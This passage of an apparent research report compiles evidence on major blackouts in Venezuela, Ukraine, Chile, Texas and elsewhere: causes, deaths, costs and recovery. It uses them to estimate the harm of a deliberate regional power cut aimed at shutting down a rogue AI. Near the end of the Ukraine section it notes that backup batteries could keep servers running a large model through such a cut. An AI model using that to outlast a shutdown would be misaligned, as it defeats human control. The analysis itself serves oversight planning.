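Just before 5 p.m. on March 7, 2019, the power failed in every state of Venezuela, a country of roughly 28 million people. Many places lacked steady power for the next week, and more large blackouts followed that month. Hyperinflation had already made the country's banknotes nearly worthless, skilled workers were emigrating, and both Nicolás Maduro and the opposition leader Juan Guaidó claimed to be president.

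### The loss of the Guri dam

The Guri hydroelectric dam, in the southeast, supplied about 80 percent of Venezuela's electricity. Three 765-kilovolt lines carried most of it to cities hundreds of kilometers away. *Análisis de falla del Sistema Eléctrico Nacional* (Molina Guzmán, 2019) is an early engineering account of the failure. Molina Guzmán, who headed the electrical engineering school at the Central University of Venezuela, presumed that a fire near the Malena substation had overheated all three lines and that protective equipment had then disconnected them.

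That left the dam with 7,000 to 8,000 MW it could no longer deliver. Its turbines sped up, and the controls began disconnecting generators to bring the frequency down. The controls could not do this smoothly enough, so the staff shut down the whole plant. The power plants at two smaller dams downstream failed next, followed by the few fuel-burning power stations still running.

Guri shows how a sudden loss of load can make a small group of generators spin too fast. If the dams had 10 GW of machines with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, a surplus of 7.5 GW would initially raise the frequency by 60 × 7.5 / (2 × 4 × 10) = 5.6 Hz per second. The frequency would be 3 percent too high in about a third of a second. Water turbines are slow to throttle, because closing their gates too fast sends a pressure surge through the pipes. A deliberate cut could cause the same failure if it left a large power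 station connected to too few customers.

### Failed restarts and a second wave

Molina Guzmán estimated that a well-equipped utility could have restored power to the country in four to six hours. That is too optimistic, because he based it on the average length of power interruptions in 2008 and 2013, few of which can have been total collapses. Spain, which had better equipment and help from France, still needed most of a day to restore power.

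José Aguilar, a Venezuelan power consultant based in Chicago, studied power levels around the country and concluded that operators had tried and failed to restart Guri four times by Sunday, March 10. The latest attempt had led to an explosion at a smaller substation nearby. Aguilar told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Independent, that each failure broke something else. Restarting the plant required synchronizing as many as nine turbines, and the most experienced operators had left because of low pay and fear of the secret police. Reporters who visited the main substation between Guri and the cities that Sunday found soldiers and police but no employees.

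The second wave began on March 25. MR Online, a socialist website, and Argus' *Venezuela blackout cuts oil flow, mutes protests* describe how it unfolded.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 7 | Guri shuts down and the whole country loses power |
| March 9 | A substation near Guri explodes during a restart |
| March 12 | Power returns to many areas, including parts of the west |
| March 14 | Most of the country has power |
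| March 25, 1:30 p.m. | Power fails again, but returns to Caracas within three hours |
| March 25, 9:50 p.m. | Power fails a second time, after a fire at Guri's substation |
| About two days later | A large transformer at the same substation explodes |
| March 29 and 30 | Two more large blackouts |
| March 31 | Maduro announces 30 days of rationing |

The substation had three of these transformers. After the explosion, one of the remaining two was working at less than half its capacity. If all three were the same size, the substation had lost more than half its total capacity.

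### Sabotage or a brush fire

Within hours of the first blackout, Maduro's government blamed a cyberattack by the United States. It later claimed that "electromagnetic" attacks had followed and accused the opposition of helping. It published no evidence. Crisis Group notes that the government did not blame the sanctions the United States had imposed on the oil industry that January.

Engineers replied that Guri's control system had no internet connection. This makes a cyberattack much harder but does not rule one out, since an insider could still tamper with the system. The evidence for a fire is stronger. Associated Press (2019) reported that Aguilar and a mapping specialist at Texas Tech University used NASA satellite data to find three fires close to the 765-kilovolt lines on the day of the blackout. Losing one line could have overloaded the other two. Two engineers cited in *Blackouts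 in Venezuela* (Viscidi and Graham, 2021) said crews had stopped clearing brush under the lines three years earlier.

The satellite data cannot show whether flames reached the wires or who started the fire. Aguilar, who had first suspected a major failure inside Guri's turbines a few days earlier, said he would need the control room's records to be certain. A fire under neglected lines is still the best-supported explanation, and a brush fire at Guri on March 25 makes it more plausible.

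Days later, good Venezuelan engineers with no access to the control room still could not tell whether a fire or broken turbines had caused the blackout. Officials who suspected an AI of attacking the grid might have just as much trouble ruling out an ordinary fault, and would have much less time to decide.

### Why the west waited longest

In the western state of Zulia, many people had been without power for more than 100 hours by March 12. Molina Guzmán offered two possible reasons for the slow recovery. The first was that the Malena substation may have been badly damaged. In that case, power from the dams could reach the center and west only through older 400-kilovolt lines, which could carry 15 to 20 percent of the dams' output, or by his figures about 1,400 to 1,900 MW for most of the country's population. The second was that the turbines at Guri may have been damaged when they sped up.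 He estimated that it would take 15 to 60 days to repair the substation and one to three years to repair turbines. Most of the country had power again two days after he wrote, so the damage was probably less severe than he feared.

Weak lines would have mattered less if Zulia could have generated enough of its own power. Its power stations had a combined capacity of 2,918 MW, but only 395 MW was working because the rest lacked maintenance or fuel. Without enough local generation, a region at the far end of a long line has to wait for power until regions closer to the source are supplied.

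The government also favored the capital when it rationed power. Its April schedule exempted Caracas, while Zulia's governor announced daily cuts of four to six hours. Amnesty International (2019) reported that the cuts there could last for days and that children had only one week of classes in March. The shortages have continued. Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelans Rage as Blackouts Intensify* (2026) describes street protests that August over longer and more frequent cuts, which had begun to reach even Caracas.

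### Deaths in the hospitals

Most death figures come from Doctors for Health, a network that surveys Venezuelan hospitals. It had counted 21 deaths by the night of March 10. By March 13 the count was 27, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Darkness Remains, Sick Children Wait* (2019). Its final count for the first blackout was at least 46 deaths, with six more in the second wave by the end of the month, according to NBC Boston's *Venezuela's Hospitals See Rising Death Toll From Blackouts*.

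The early count covered only 40 large hospitals, according to Panamá América's *Aseguran que el apagón ya cobró la vida* (2019). That article's headline gives a toll of more than 80, which may be a confusion with the number of hours the power had been off. Its text supports 36 deaths at most, by adding the 21 hospital deaths to the 15 deaths of dialysis patients counted by Codevida, a coalition of health groups. That sum may count some patients twice.

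The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR 2019), part of the Organization of American States, cited reports of 25 deaths in medical facilities and 20 among people who had missed dialysis. The United Nations human rights office's *Human rights in the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (OHCHR 2019) cites reports of 40 deaths. Its sources are one interview and a newsletter from a Venezuelan charity, so it adds little independent confirmation.

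Politics affected the figures on both sides. Julio Castro, who leads the doctors' survey, supported Guaidó, according to 1News' *Venezuelan hospitals struggle to tend patients without power* (2019). The health minister denied that anyone had died because of the blackout and said that 90 percent of public hospitals' generators were working. Doctors quoted in MercoPress' *Lack of water and power collapses Venezuelan public hospitals* (2019) said that generators were damaged or had no fuel. The doctors' survey had found only 55 percent of generators working the previous winter.

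Notife's *El mortal apagón en un hospital de Caracas* reports that the same survey counted 49 patients who died during power cuts between mid-November 2018 and mid-January 2019, or 0.8 a day. During the March blackout, about 6.6 died a day, eight times as many. The doctors also attributed 1,557 patient deaths between November and February to a lack of supplies, which is about 13 a day, or twice the rate during the blackout.

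None of these figures includes people who died at home. If 28 million people lost power for an average of three to five days, the outage totaled 84 to 140 million person-days, and 46 deaths is about 0.3 to 0.5 per million person-days. That is close to the rates based on identified deaths in New York and Spain, which were probably far too low. At New York's excess-death rate of nine per million person-days, Venezuela would have had roughly 750 to 1,250 deaths. The true figure could be higher, because hospitals had so little in reserve. Checking it would require reliable death records, and the UN office found that official statistics had been scarce since at least 2015. Emigration would also make the expected number of deaths uncertain, as it did in Puerto Rico.

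### Water, cash and the looting of Maracaibo

Caracas lies about 900 meters above sea level, and most of its water must be pumped uphill. When the pumps stopped, people filled containers from streams, storm drains and the Guaire River, which carries the city's sewage. The IACHR reported that 73 percent of hospitals had no water supply on March 11. Drivers lined up for gasoline, and hospitals competed for the same scarce fuel to run their generators.

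People also had trouble paying for things. Hyperinflation had made cash so scarce that Venezuelans used bank cards even for small purchases, but card readers need electricity and a phone connection. Shops whose readers still worked had very long lines. Others accepted only US dollars, which many people did not have.

In Maracaibo, Zulia's capital, people at first played dominoes and cooked their meat together before it spoiled, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Sack of Maracaibo* (2019). Looting started when food and water began to run out. BloombergQuint's *Venezuela's Oil Capital Was Ransacked When the Lights Went Out* dates it to Saturday afternoon, two days into the blackout, when an ice company demanded payment in dollars and a crowd ransacked its factory. Caracas Chronicles says it began on Sunday. About 500 businesses were looted over the following days, including 105 of the 270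 shops in one mall, according to Euronews' *Shopping centre looted amid Venezuela blackout* (2019). Police did little to stop the looters. A reporter who toured the damage for a day saw one squad car, whose officers said nobody would get protection.

The looting in Maracaibo suggests that long blackouts are more likely to lead to looting than short ones, especially where people cannot pay for food. Even in a rich region, people could be unable to pay after several days, since many households there keep little cash. Officials would also struggle to tell people what was happening. During the second wave of blackouts, most Venezuelans could not hear Guaidó's call for protests because they had no electricity or internet.

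### What it cost

Viscidi and Graham cite early estimates that put the loss at more than $875 million, but do not explain how those estimates were calculated. The investment bank Torino Capital estimated $1 billion in lost output. Venezuela's economy was producing very roughly $70 billion a year, or $190 million a day, so both figures equal about five days of national output. The estimates may assume that almost all economic activity stopped for that long.

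Fedecámaras, the main business association, estimated $50 million in losses from the first hours of looting in Maracaibo, according to Caracas Chronicles' *In Maracaibo, the Local Government Takes the Side of the Looters* (2019). It expected the outage to cost firms more than $200 million, according to Business Insurance's *$200 million in damage after Pepsi plant, 500 business ransacked*. The two estimates probably overlap.

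By the output method, a day without power costs about $7 per Venezuelan, compared with $190 per Texan. The difference comes from income and doesn't measure how much people suffered. Some of the damage was lasting: molten aluminum hardens inside a smelter that loses power for too long, and the blackout damaged equipment at the state-owned smelter Venalum. Several steel and aluminum plants, already failing, shut down. Argus reported that oil production in the Orinoco belt fell from around 700,000 barrels a day to less than 100,000 in the second wave of blackouts. At $55 a barrel, that is a loss of about $33 million a day from the country's main source of foreign currency.

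### The Caracas outage of January 3, 2026

Parts of Caracas lost power again during the US military operation that captured Maduro on January 3, 2026. This time there is good evidence that the cut was deliberate. President Trump said the city's lights were "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have", as quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), and US officials later told the New York Times the same thing. This does not make Maduro's claim about 2019 much more likely, since the evidence about the cause of that blackout still points to a fire.

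The length of the outage is less certain. *Unnamed officials tell NYT precise cyber op took out Venezuela's power grid* (Goodin, 2026) reports the officials as saying that most residents of the capital lost power for only a few minutes, but that some neighborhoods near the base where US forces seized Maduro had none for three days.

The officials had an obvious interest in describing the operation as precise. In a statement reproduced by Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm in wars, the state utility Corpoelec said that the attack had severely damaged two substations and listed more than 40 districts and neighborhoods still without power on January 4. Corpoelec had its own reasons to emphasize the damage, but its list fits the officials' admission that some areas waited days for power.

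Medical workers said they knew of no deaths in hospitals, according to Latin Times. The cut came before dawn, when most people were asleep, and years of blackouts had led many hospitals to install generators. As in 2019, such reports would not include deaths at home.

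## Ukraine's power system under attack, 2022 to 2026

Russia has bombed Ukraine's power stations and substations since October 2022, causing a prolonged electricity shortage rather than a sudden collapse like Venezuela's. By February 2026 it had struck the energy system 5,796 times, according to UA.NEWS's *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. Most Ukrainians have still had power for at least part of most days. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, concludes that Russia's attacks in the winter of 2025 to 2026 significantly weakened the power system but again failed to paralyze it.

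### Lost capacity and hours without power

Before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukraine had 44.1 GW of available generating capacity and needed about 26 GW in winter, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Energy Infrastructure* (2024). Russian forces then occupied territory containing about 18 GW of that capacity, including the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which had met a fifth of the country's needs. *Ukraine’s energy future hinges on reform as war damage tops $88bn* (Aris, 2026) gives a prewar total of just under 60 GW, probably because it counts every plant's full rated capacity.

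In the first winter of attacks, Russia mostly hit substations. In 2024 it concentrated on power stations, which take longer to repair. That year's strikes had removed about 9 GW of generating capacity by July. Demand had also fallen, as people fled and Ukraine lost territory, but supply still fell short. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) estimates that conventional power stations could supply only 10.5 to 12 GW in the winter of 2025 to 2026, against a peak demand of 18 GW.

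| Period | Generating capacity | Time without power |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | Nearly half lost by April 2023 | Five weeks in total for the average household |
| Winter of 2023 to 2024 | 17.8 GW, against a peak of 18.5 GW | Little, because imports covered the gap |
| Summer of 2024 | Another 9 GW lost | 12 hours or more a day in some areas, including Kyiv |
| Winter of 2025 to 2026 | 10.5 to 12 GW from conventional plants | Almost 12 hours on the worst day measured, averaged across regions |
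| November and early December 2026 | More than Ukraine was using, according to its president on November 7 | 2 to 14 hours under the schedules for December 3 |

The five weeks without power in 2022 fell between October 10 and December 31, so the average household had no power for about ten hours a day during that period. If roughly 30 million people lived in government-held Ukraine, the total was about a billion person-days of outage, three times Puerto Rico's total after Hurricane Maria. But most Ukrainians got power back within hours and had it long enough to charge batteries, cook and fill containers with water, whereas the average Puerto Rican household waited months.

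The worst weeks came in January and February 2026, during Ukraine's coldest winter since 2010. Throughout January, millions of people had electricity for only a few hours a day, according to *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026). On February 7, Russia hit substations and high-voltage lines, which forced nuclear plants to reduce their output, according to *Ydinvoimalat vähentävät tuotantoaan pommitusten takia Ukrainassa* (Verkkouutiset). The average daily outage peaked the next day and had fallen below two hours by early March.

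Russia resumed mass attacks at the end of the summer. On November 3, 2026, it hit energy facilities in 10 regions and halted three thermal power stations belonging to DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026). Many residents had begun leaving Kyiv. A month later, UNN's *On December 3, outage schedules will be in effect in Ukraine* (2026) reported planned cuts of up to 14 hours.

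Much of the shortage this time comes from damage to the grid. President Zelenskyy said on November 7 that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used, but that damaged substations had left Kyiv and other northern, eastern and central regions short (Outlook India, *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*). That week Ukraine exported 61,400 MWh (UA.NEWS, *The power outage schedules for November 15 will be in effect*, 2026), an average of 365 MW, while homes elsewhere in the country had no power.

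Total generation may also fall short as the winter goes on. Strikes on November 20 forced nuclear plants to reduce output, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine*. The Ukrainian research group DiXi Group expects shortages in 8 percent of hours between November and March if the weather is moderate and Russia destroys no further significant capacity. It expects shortages in 68 percent of hours if attacks are heavier, according to UA.NEWS's *Zimą Ukraina stanie w obliczu niedoboru energii elektrycznej niezależnie od scenariusza* (2026). Three days at −20°C on top of new damage could leave the country up to 6.67 GW short.

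### How operators kept the grid running

Ukrenergo, the state grid operator, decides how much demand to cut, and regional companies publish the hours for each group of customers. The groups take turns, as in South Africa. Ukraine has six groups, so if one is always off, each customer loses power for four hours a day. If three and a half are always off, 58 percent of customers are without power at any moment, and each customer loses it for 14 hours a day.

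Scheduled outages are not shared perfectly equally. In a timetable for the Zaporizhzhia region in UA.NEWS's *In Ukraine, on December 1, power outages*, each half-group lost power for between 7.5 and 13.5 hours, with an average of 10.6. Factories get a limit on how much power they can use and are not necessarily cut off completely. After a damaging strike, Ukrenergo can order emergency cuts with no fixed end. When it did so in four districts around Kyiv on December 4, the usual timetables stopped applying there, according to UA.NEWS's *4 grudnia w czterech powiatach obwodu kijowskiego wprowadzono awaryjne przerwy* (2026).

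Crews restore power to critical services first. In June 2024 the authorities announced that they would also prioritize communities near the front line.

#### Imports

Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion. During the winter of 2025 to 2026, imports averaged 775 MW until January 17, when Ukraine raised its cap on wholesale prices to about €300 per MWh. They then averaged more than 1,700 MW, because foreign sellers could earn more by sending power to Ukraine. The higher imports covered about a quarter of the gap between conventional capacity and peak demand. Cross-border lines could carry at most 2,450 MW to Ukraine and Moldova together, and weak links inside Ukraine kept some of this power from reaching the center and east.

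#### Transformers and repair crews

By April 2023 the war had damaged 45 percent of the large transformers that connect Ukraine's high-voltage lines. Energy executives told the UN monitors that some destroyed equipment could take a year or more to manufacture and install. Ukraine therefore keeps spare equipment and concentrates air defenses around the main substations. Stubbe and colleagues found that crews often repaired transmission equipment within hours or days, sometimes by improvising.

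Repair work is dangerous, and more than 300 energy workers have died since 2022. DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households in November 2026 alone, though that figure probably counts many homes more than once because they lost power repeatedly. Interviewees in the study that counted the 5,796 strikes estimated that critical infrastructure lacked 25 to 30 percent of the staff it needed.

#### Batteries and small generators

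Ukraine imported more than €2.5 billion worth of batteries between February 2022 and September 2025, and spent even more on generators and engines. The government also started paying apartment owners' associations to install backup equipment, and 400 buildings received money in the first month.

One installation at the Mykolaiv water utility has 38 kilowatts of solar panels and a 205-kilowatt-hour battery. On January 14, 2026, its pumps ran through a blackout of about 12 hours. Over 11 days that month, the panels produced 344 kilowatt-hours, about 17 percent of what the pumps used. The pumps therefore used about 8 kilowatts on average, so a full battery could run them for roughly a day. In winter the battery matters far more than the panels, but it has to recharge from the grid between cuts.

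Diesel generators need regular fuel deliveries. Ukraine gets its fuel from many countries, and OSW found that Russian attacks had not disrupted the supply.

### How heating and water fail

Most Ukrainian city apartments have district heating. A central plant heats water, and electric pumps push it through pipes to the radiators. Many of these plants also generate electricity and use the leftover heat for homes, so a single strike can cut off both electricity and heat. Even an undamaged plant can't heat a tower block if the pumps have no power.

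Nearly 95 percent of Kyiv's three million residents depend on central heating. In January 2026, Russia repeatedly struck two of the city's combined heat and power plants, and each time nearly 6,000 buildings lost their heating. The authorities eventually announced that more than 1,100 of them would get no central heating for the rest of the winter. People without heating plug in electric heaters, which adds demand when the grid is least able to meet it.

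Troieshchyna, a Kyiv district of 260,000 people, depends on one high-voltage substation and one combined heat and power plant. Across the river, small boiler houses and well-protected local plants made the heating supply more resilient. The city of Zaporizhzhia installed 12.5 MW of small generating units in its heating system so its large boiler plants could run without the grid during winter peaks.

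High-rise buildings without a generator also lose their water, as happened in New York in 2003, and in freezing weather the water left in exposed pipes can freeze and damage the building. Most water utilities lack enough backup power for a long outage, so they ration water and lower the pressure. Sewage systems can't ration as easily because waste keeps arriving. Most of Ukraine's sewage systems were not prepared for blackouts longer than three days, after which sewage could back up into the streets or flow untreated into rivers.

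### Harm to civilians

The UN monitors verified that strikes on the power system directly killed at least 116 people in the first winter and 18 between March and August 2024. They also interviewed people about the outages. After one strike in Dnipro cut power for three days, a district hospital had to transfer its patients. Some medical facilities burned 700 liters of generator fuel a day, and the generators often could not run the elevators. One older woman could not get to the third floor for a planned operation until the power returned hours later.

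During outages, people who could not manage the stairs were trapped in their apartments. In July 2024, 49 percent of the people UN agencies interviewed as they left Ukraine gave the lack of electricity, water or heating as a reason. The UN Human Rights Office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) reports that in the winter of 2025 to 2026 indoor temperatures fell far below what the World Health Organization considers safe. It concludes that Russia's attacks appear to have violated the laws of war. It also describes Ukrainian strikes that reportedly caused outages in Russia's Belgorod region.

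Nobody has a reliable count of the people who died because of the outages. As in earlier blackouts, death certificates would rarely mention the outage. Doctors told Physicians for Human Rights that power failures had delayed operations and that patients had suffered irregular heartbeats.

Millions of Ukrainians have moved, which makes excess deaths hard to estimate, as migration did in Puerto Rico. At the rate of New York's 2003 blackout, about nine deaths per million person-days, the outages of late 2022 would have caused about 9,500 deaths. At a prewar death rate of roughly 15 per 1,000 a year, about 102,000 of 30 million people would have died in those 83 days anyway. An excess of 9 percent would be far too large to be chance, but a 9 percent error in the population estimate, or 2.7 million people, could hide all of those deaths or show an excess where there was none.

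New York's rate may also be wrong for Ukraine. It is probably too high for power cuts of a few hours, because an oxygen machine's battery can recharge between them. It could be too low for people who spend weeks in an unheated apartment. Comparing regions within Ukraine would not resolve this, because the regions with the longest outages also tended to be closer to the fighting.

### Repair bills and lost output

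In their fifth joint assessment, the World Bank, the Ukrainian government, the European Commission and the UN put direct damage from the whole war at $195.1 billion by the end of 2025 and recovery costs at $587.7 billion over ten years, according to UNDP's *Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) attributes $90.6 billion of the recovery costs to the energy sector, including $71 billion for power stations. The energy figure covers modernization as well as replacing what Russia destroyed. A deliberate power cut that went to plan would create almost none of these costs.

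The output lost to the outages is more relevant. In January 2026 the central bank expected electricity supply to fall 6 percent short of demand over the year, and estimated that this would slow economic growth by 0.4 percentage points, according to Ukrinform's *Energy deficit to slow economic growth this year by 0.4%* (2026). The output method used earlier would put the loss at 6 percent. The bank had previously assumed a 3 percent shortfall, so its 0.4 points may cover only the additional 3 percentage points. Even then, the output method would overstate the loss more than sevenfold.

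The Kyiv School of Economics expected a larger loss. Its forecast for the first quarter of 2026, reported by Fortune (2026), put lost output at 1 to 2 percent of GDP if businesses adapted and as much as 2 to 3 percent if the failures persisted. Even the upper figure is modest for a country where people were losing power for many hours a day. Businesses could plan around the outage schedules or run generators, though one owner told Fortune that generator power cost her 15 to 20 percent more than grid power and that her profitability had halved, partly because of the outages.

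### What would carry over to a deliberate cut

Ukraine's low output losses are a poor guide to the effects of a regional cut against an AI, because the power would have to stay off continuously, with no scheduled hours of supply. Technical experts told the UN monitors that scheduled cuts of a few hours would moderate the harm to civilians, while prolonged emergency blackouts would probably have severe effects. The hospital in Dnipro and the three-day limit on sewage systems are more useful evidence of what a continuous cut would do.

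A region that lost power without warning would also have only the batteries and generators it already owned. Ukrainians have spent four years buying equipment and learning when to cook, which pumps to protect and which neighbors need help on the stairs. Officials elsewhere could make some of these preparations before a blackout, starting with backup power for water, sewage and heating pumps.

Outside help should be easier to provide in a deliberate regional blackout than in Ukraine. If the surrounding regions still had power, they could send fuel, mobile generators and crews the same day, and the crews would not be under fire. Public patience is harder to predict. Ukrainians can see who is attacking them, and they know that operators cut their power to keep the grid running. People might be less willing to accept a blackout that their own government imposed because of software they could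 not see, especially if officials could not tell them when the power would return.

The equipment that protects people from blackouts can also keep computers running. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts. The Mykolaiv water utility's installation can deliver 30 kilowatts, enough for three such servers, whose combined memory can hold the trillion-parameter model described earlier. They could run for nearly seven hours on a full battery.

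## What the cases have in common, and an estimate for a deliberate cut

The table below compares six blackouts covered earlier with a new case, Chile's nationwide blackout of February 2025. *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) measures its effects from card payments. "Most back" means that roughly four-fifths of load or customers had been restored. A dash marks a figure that is missing or too uncertain to use.

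| Blackout | People (person-days) | Most back; all back | Deaths attributed; excess deaths | Cost | Deaths per million person-days: attributed; excess | Cost per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, 2003 | 50 million (31 million) | 19 hours; 4 days | 6; 90 (New York City only) | $4–10 billion | 0.6; 9 | $130–320 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million (345 million) | 4–6 months; 11 months | 64; 2,975 | About $10 billion | 0.2; 9 | $30 |
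| Venezuela, March 2019 | 28 million (84–140 million) | 1 week; — | 46; — | $0.9–1 billion | 0.3–0.5; — | $6–12 |
| Texas, 2021 | 11–20 million (15–34 million) | 3 days; 2 weeks | 246; 702 | $80–130 billion | 7–16; 20–46 | $2,400–8,500 |
| Ukraine, October–December 2022 | 30 million (1 billion) | Rotating cuts | —; — | — | —; — | — |
| Chile, February 2025 | 17 million (6 million) | 9 hours; next day | —; — | $36–70 million (card sales only) | —; — | $6–11 |
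| Mainland Spain, April 2025 | 45 million (19 million) | 14 hours; 26 hours | 7; — | $1.8–5.1 billion | 0.4; — | $95–270 |

The two-week figure for Texas comes from *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods*. The ordered cuts ended after 71 hours, so the figure probably includes time spent repairing lines that ice had broken.

Attributed deaths are a poor basis for comparing blackouts, because the count depends mostly on how hard officials looked. Excess deaths were 15 times the attributed count in New York, 46 times in Puerto Rico and three times in Texas, where officials searched more widely.

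Excess deaths are a better measure, but only New York's figure comes from a blackout that didn't coincide with a storm, a freeze or a war. Cold explains much of the Texas rate. Puerto Rico's rate matches New York's partly by coincidence, because it averages the dangerous first days with months in which people had found generators and ice. The best available rate for a deliberate cut is therefore nine deaths per million person-days, based on only two days in New York City.

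The 2003 and Spanish blackouts had similar costs, although adjusting for inflation raises the 2003 range to about $230 to $570 per person-day. Both hit rich regions and left the grids largely undamaged. Burst pipes dominate the Texan cost, and low incomes reduce the Venezuelan one. The Chilean figure is low mainly because it covers so few of the losses.

### The price of a lost megawatt-hour

Chile's blackout provides the clearest evidence of economic effects because nothing else went wrong that day. A fault in the control equipment of one transmission line cut power to more than 90 percent of the population at 3:16 p.m., and most customers had no power until around midnight. Gonzales and colleagues compared card spending with the same days in earlier years. Spending fell by 35 percent on the day of the blackout, but people made up about half of the loss over the next four days.

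The share of lost sales that was later recovered varied by type of purchase. Car sales fell by 60 percent and then recovered nearly all of the loss. Supermarkets lost 25 percent of sales and recovered less than half of that, and department stores recovered little.

The blackout left about 32,200 MWh unserved, so the loss was $2,170 per MWh on the day, or $1,118 once the later recovery is counted. Gonzales and colleagues call this a lower bound because it leaves out lost production, inconvenience and danger. Chile's energy commission estimated about $6,430 per MWh by surveying businesses about outages of four hours or more, and over $14,000 by the output method. Across these methods, the highest estimate for Chile is more than twelve times the lowest.

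Gonzales and colleagues also found that places that waited longer for power seemed to lose hardly any more business than places that got it back early. They suspected that operators had restored the busiest areas first. To correct for this, they used distance from the original fault and how quickly nearby power plants could restart, which both affected the wait but had little to do with local business. With this correction, each additional percentage point of lost electricity reduced spending by 1.9 percent, rather than 0.1 percent. If a cut kept a whole region off for a fixed period, operators could not limit the losses by restoring the most valuable places first.

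Grid planners mostly use surveys to estimate what outages cost. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) draws on a consulting firm's survey of Texans about outages on a weekday afternoon with no warning. The last column below shows the total cost for each megawatt of load switched off, which is the overall price multiplied by the number of hours.

| Length | Homes, per MWh | Small businesses, per MWh | Larger businesses, per MWh | All customers, per MWh | Total per MW |
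|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,964 | $666,907 | $22,721 | $35,685 | $36,000 |
| 2 hours | $3,303 | $407,229 | $12,783 | $21,326 | $43,000 |
| 4 hours | $2,039 | $253,454 | $8,064 | $13,340 | $53,000 |
| 8 hours | $1,407 | $195,591 | $6,507 | $10,435 | $83,000 |
| 16 hours | $1,091 | $239,280 | $9,463 | $13,581 | $217,000 |

The first hour of a blackout is expensive because everyone has to stop what they are doing. The next few hours cost less, but the hourly cost rises again after eight hours, from about $7,500 per megawatt between the fourth and eighth hours to nearly $17,000 between the eighth and sixteenth. Spoilage may be one reason. RMI, an energy research group, cites critical windows of four to eight hours for goods that must stay cold.

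Small businesses account for much of the total. A hairdresser, for example, uses very little electricity, so a modest loss of earnings works out to a very high cost per megawatt-hour. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only 3 percent of the residential customers invited in the competitive parts of the Texas market completed the survey.

Texas's regulator adopted the one-hour figure of $35,685 for planning, Utility Dive reported. The figure is reasonable for deciding whether to build a spare power plant to prevent short outages, but it would greatly overstate the cost of a day-long blackout.

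### How the cost grows over days

For longer outages, Larsen, Carvallo and colleagues (2024) combined a survey with an economic model in *Power Outage Economics Tool*. They worked with Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), which supplies Chicago and the rest of northern Illinois and is part of PJM. They asked ComEd's customers to imagine that everyone within 20 miles had lost power for one day, three days or two weeks, and to say what they would lose and do in each case.

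The answers went into a model of the regional economy, in which households and 38 industries buy from one another and prices adjust until supply meets demand. This lets the model include a factory that still has power but has to stop because its supplier does not. Berkeley Lab, the US government laboratory that led the work, has since published slightly lower dollar figures with the same percentages:

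| Length of outage | Loss of GDP | Share of three months' GDP | Equivalent in days of normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1.8 billion | 1.3% | 1.2 |
| 3 days | $3.7 billion | 2.6% | 2.4 |
| 14 days | $15.2 billion | 10.4% | 9.5 |

A one-day blackout costs slightly more than a day's output, probably because firms also have to replace spoiled materials and restart equipment. After that, the loss per day falls as people adapt. In the survey, 54 percent of large businesses would shut down for a one-day outage, but only 31 percent for a two-week one, because more would rent generators. The share of households that would temporarily move out rises from 33 percent for a one-day outage to 83 percent for a two-week one.

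Coping measures, such as paying for hotels and diesel, account for more than 70 percent of the two-week cost, according to USC Price School, whose researchers worked on the model. This probably explains an odd result in the 2024 version, in which two weeks without power reduced the region's GDP by $17.1 billion but business revenue by only $8.5 billion. Spending on hotels and diesel counts as revenue for the sellers, even though the buyers are worse off.

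The model's weak point is its assumption that the blackout ends 20 miles away. A family told this can reasonably plan to stay with relatives or book a hotel. But if all of ComEd's territory, with roughly 9 million people, were dark for two weeks, about 7.5 million people (83 percent) would be looking for somewhere to stay. Across all of PJM, the number would be 54 million, and there would not be enough hotel rooms or rental generators. The model is therefore more believable for one day than for two weeks, and for a metropolitan area than for 13 states.

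Berkeley Lab also maintains a calculator for local outages of up to a day, which estimates that a 24-hour outage for every customer in Texas would cost "tens of billions of dollars". At the Chicago model's rate of about $200 per person, Texas would lose only about $6 billion. The laboratory's two tools differ by at least a factor of three, probably because the calculator adds up answers about local outages as if a statewide outage were many local ones. In a statewide blackout, many firms could make up a day's lost sales later because their competitors had been closed too.

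None of these tools includes a monetary value for deaths. Baik, LaCommare and colleagues (2025) note that their estimates for Puerto Rico, in *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions*, largely leave out some costs, including those of illness and death.

### A blackout during a heat wave

The highest published death estimates for a city blackout come from a simulation. In *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023) simulated a blackout during a past five-day heat wave in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix. They assumed 48 hours without any power, then 72 hours in which it gradually returned, starting with the homes nearest substations. They also assumed that residents stayed at home throughout and opened their windows whenever that would cool the house.

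| City | Heat deaths with power | Heat deaths in a blackout | Extra deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Detroit | 107 | 221 | 46 |
| Phoenix | 19 | About 13,250 | 2,600 |

The last column assumes an average of three and a half days without power. Atlanta and Detroit fall on either side of New York's rate of nine, but Phoenix's rate is far higher, with almost 1 percent of the population dying.

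The Phoenix figure depends heavily on one step. Epidemiologists know how deaths rise with the temperature outdoors, but in a blackout the danger is indoors. Stone and colleagues therefore estimated the temperature that each resident would experience over the day, *E*, and fitted its normal relationship to the outdoor temperature, *T*, while the power was on. In simplified form:

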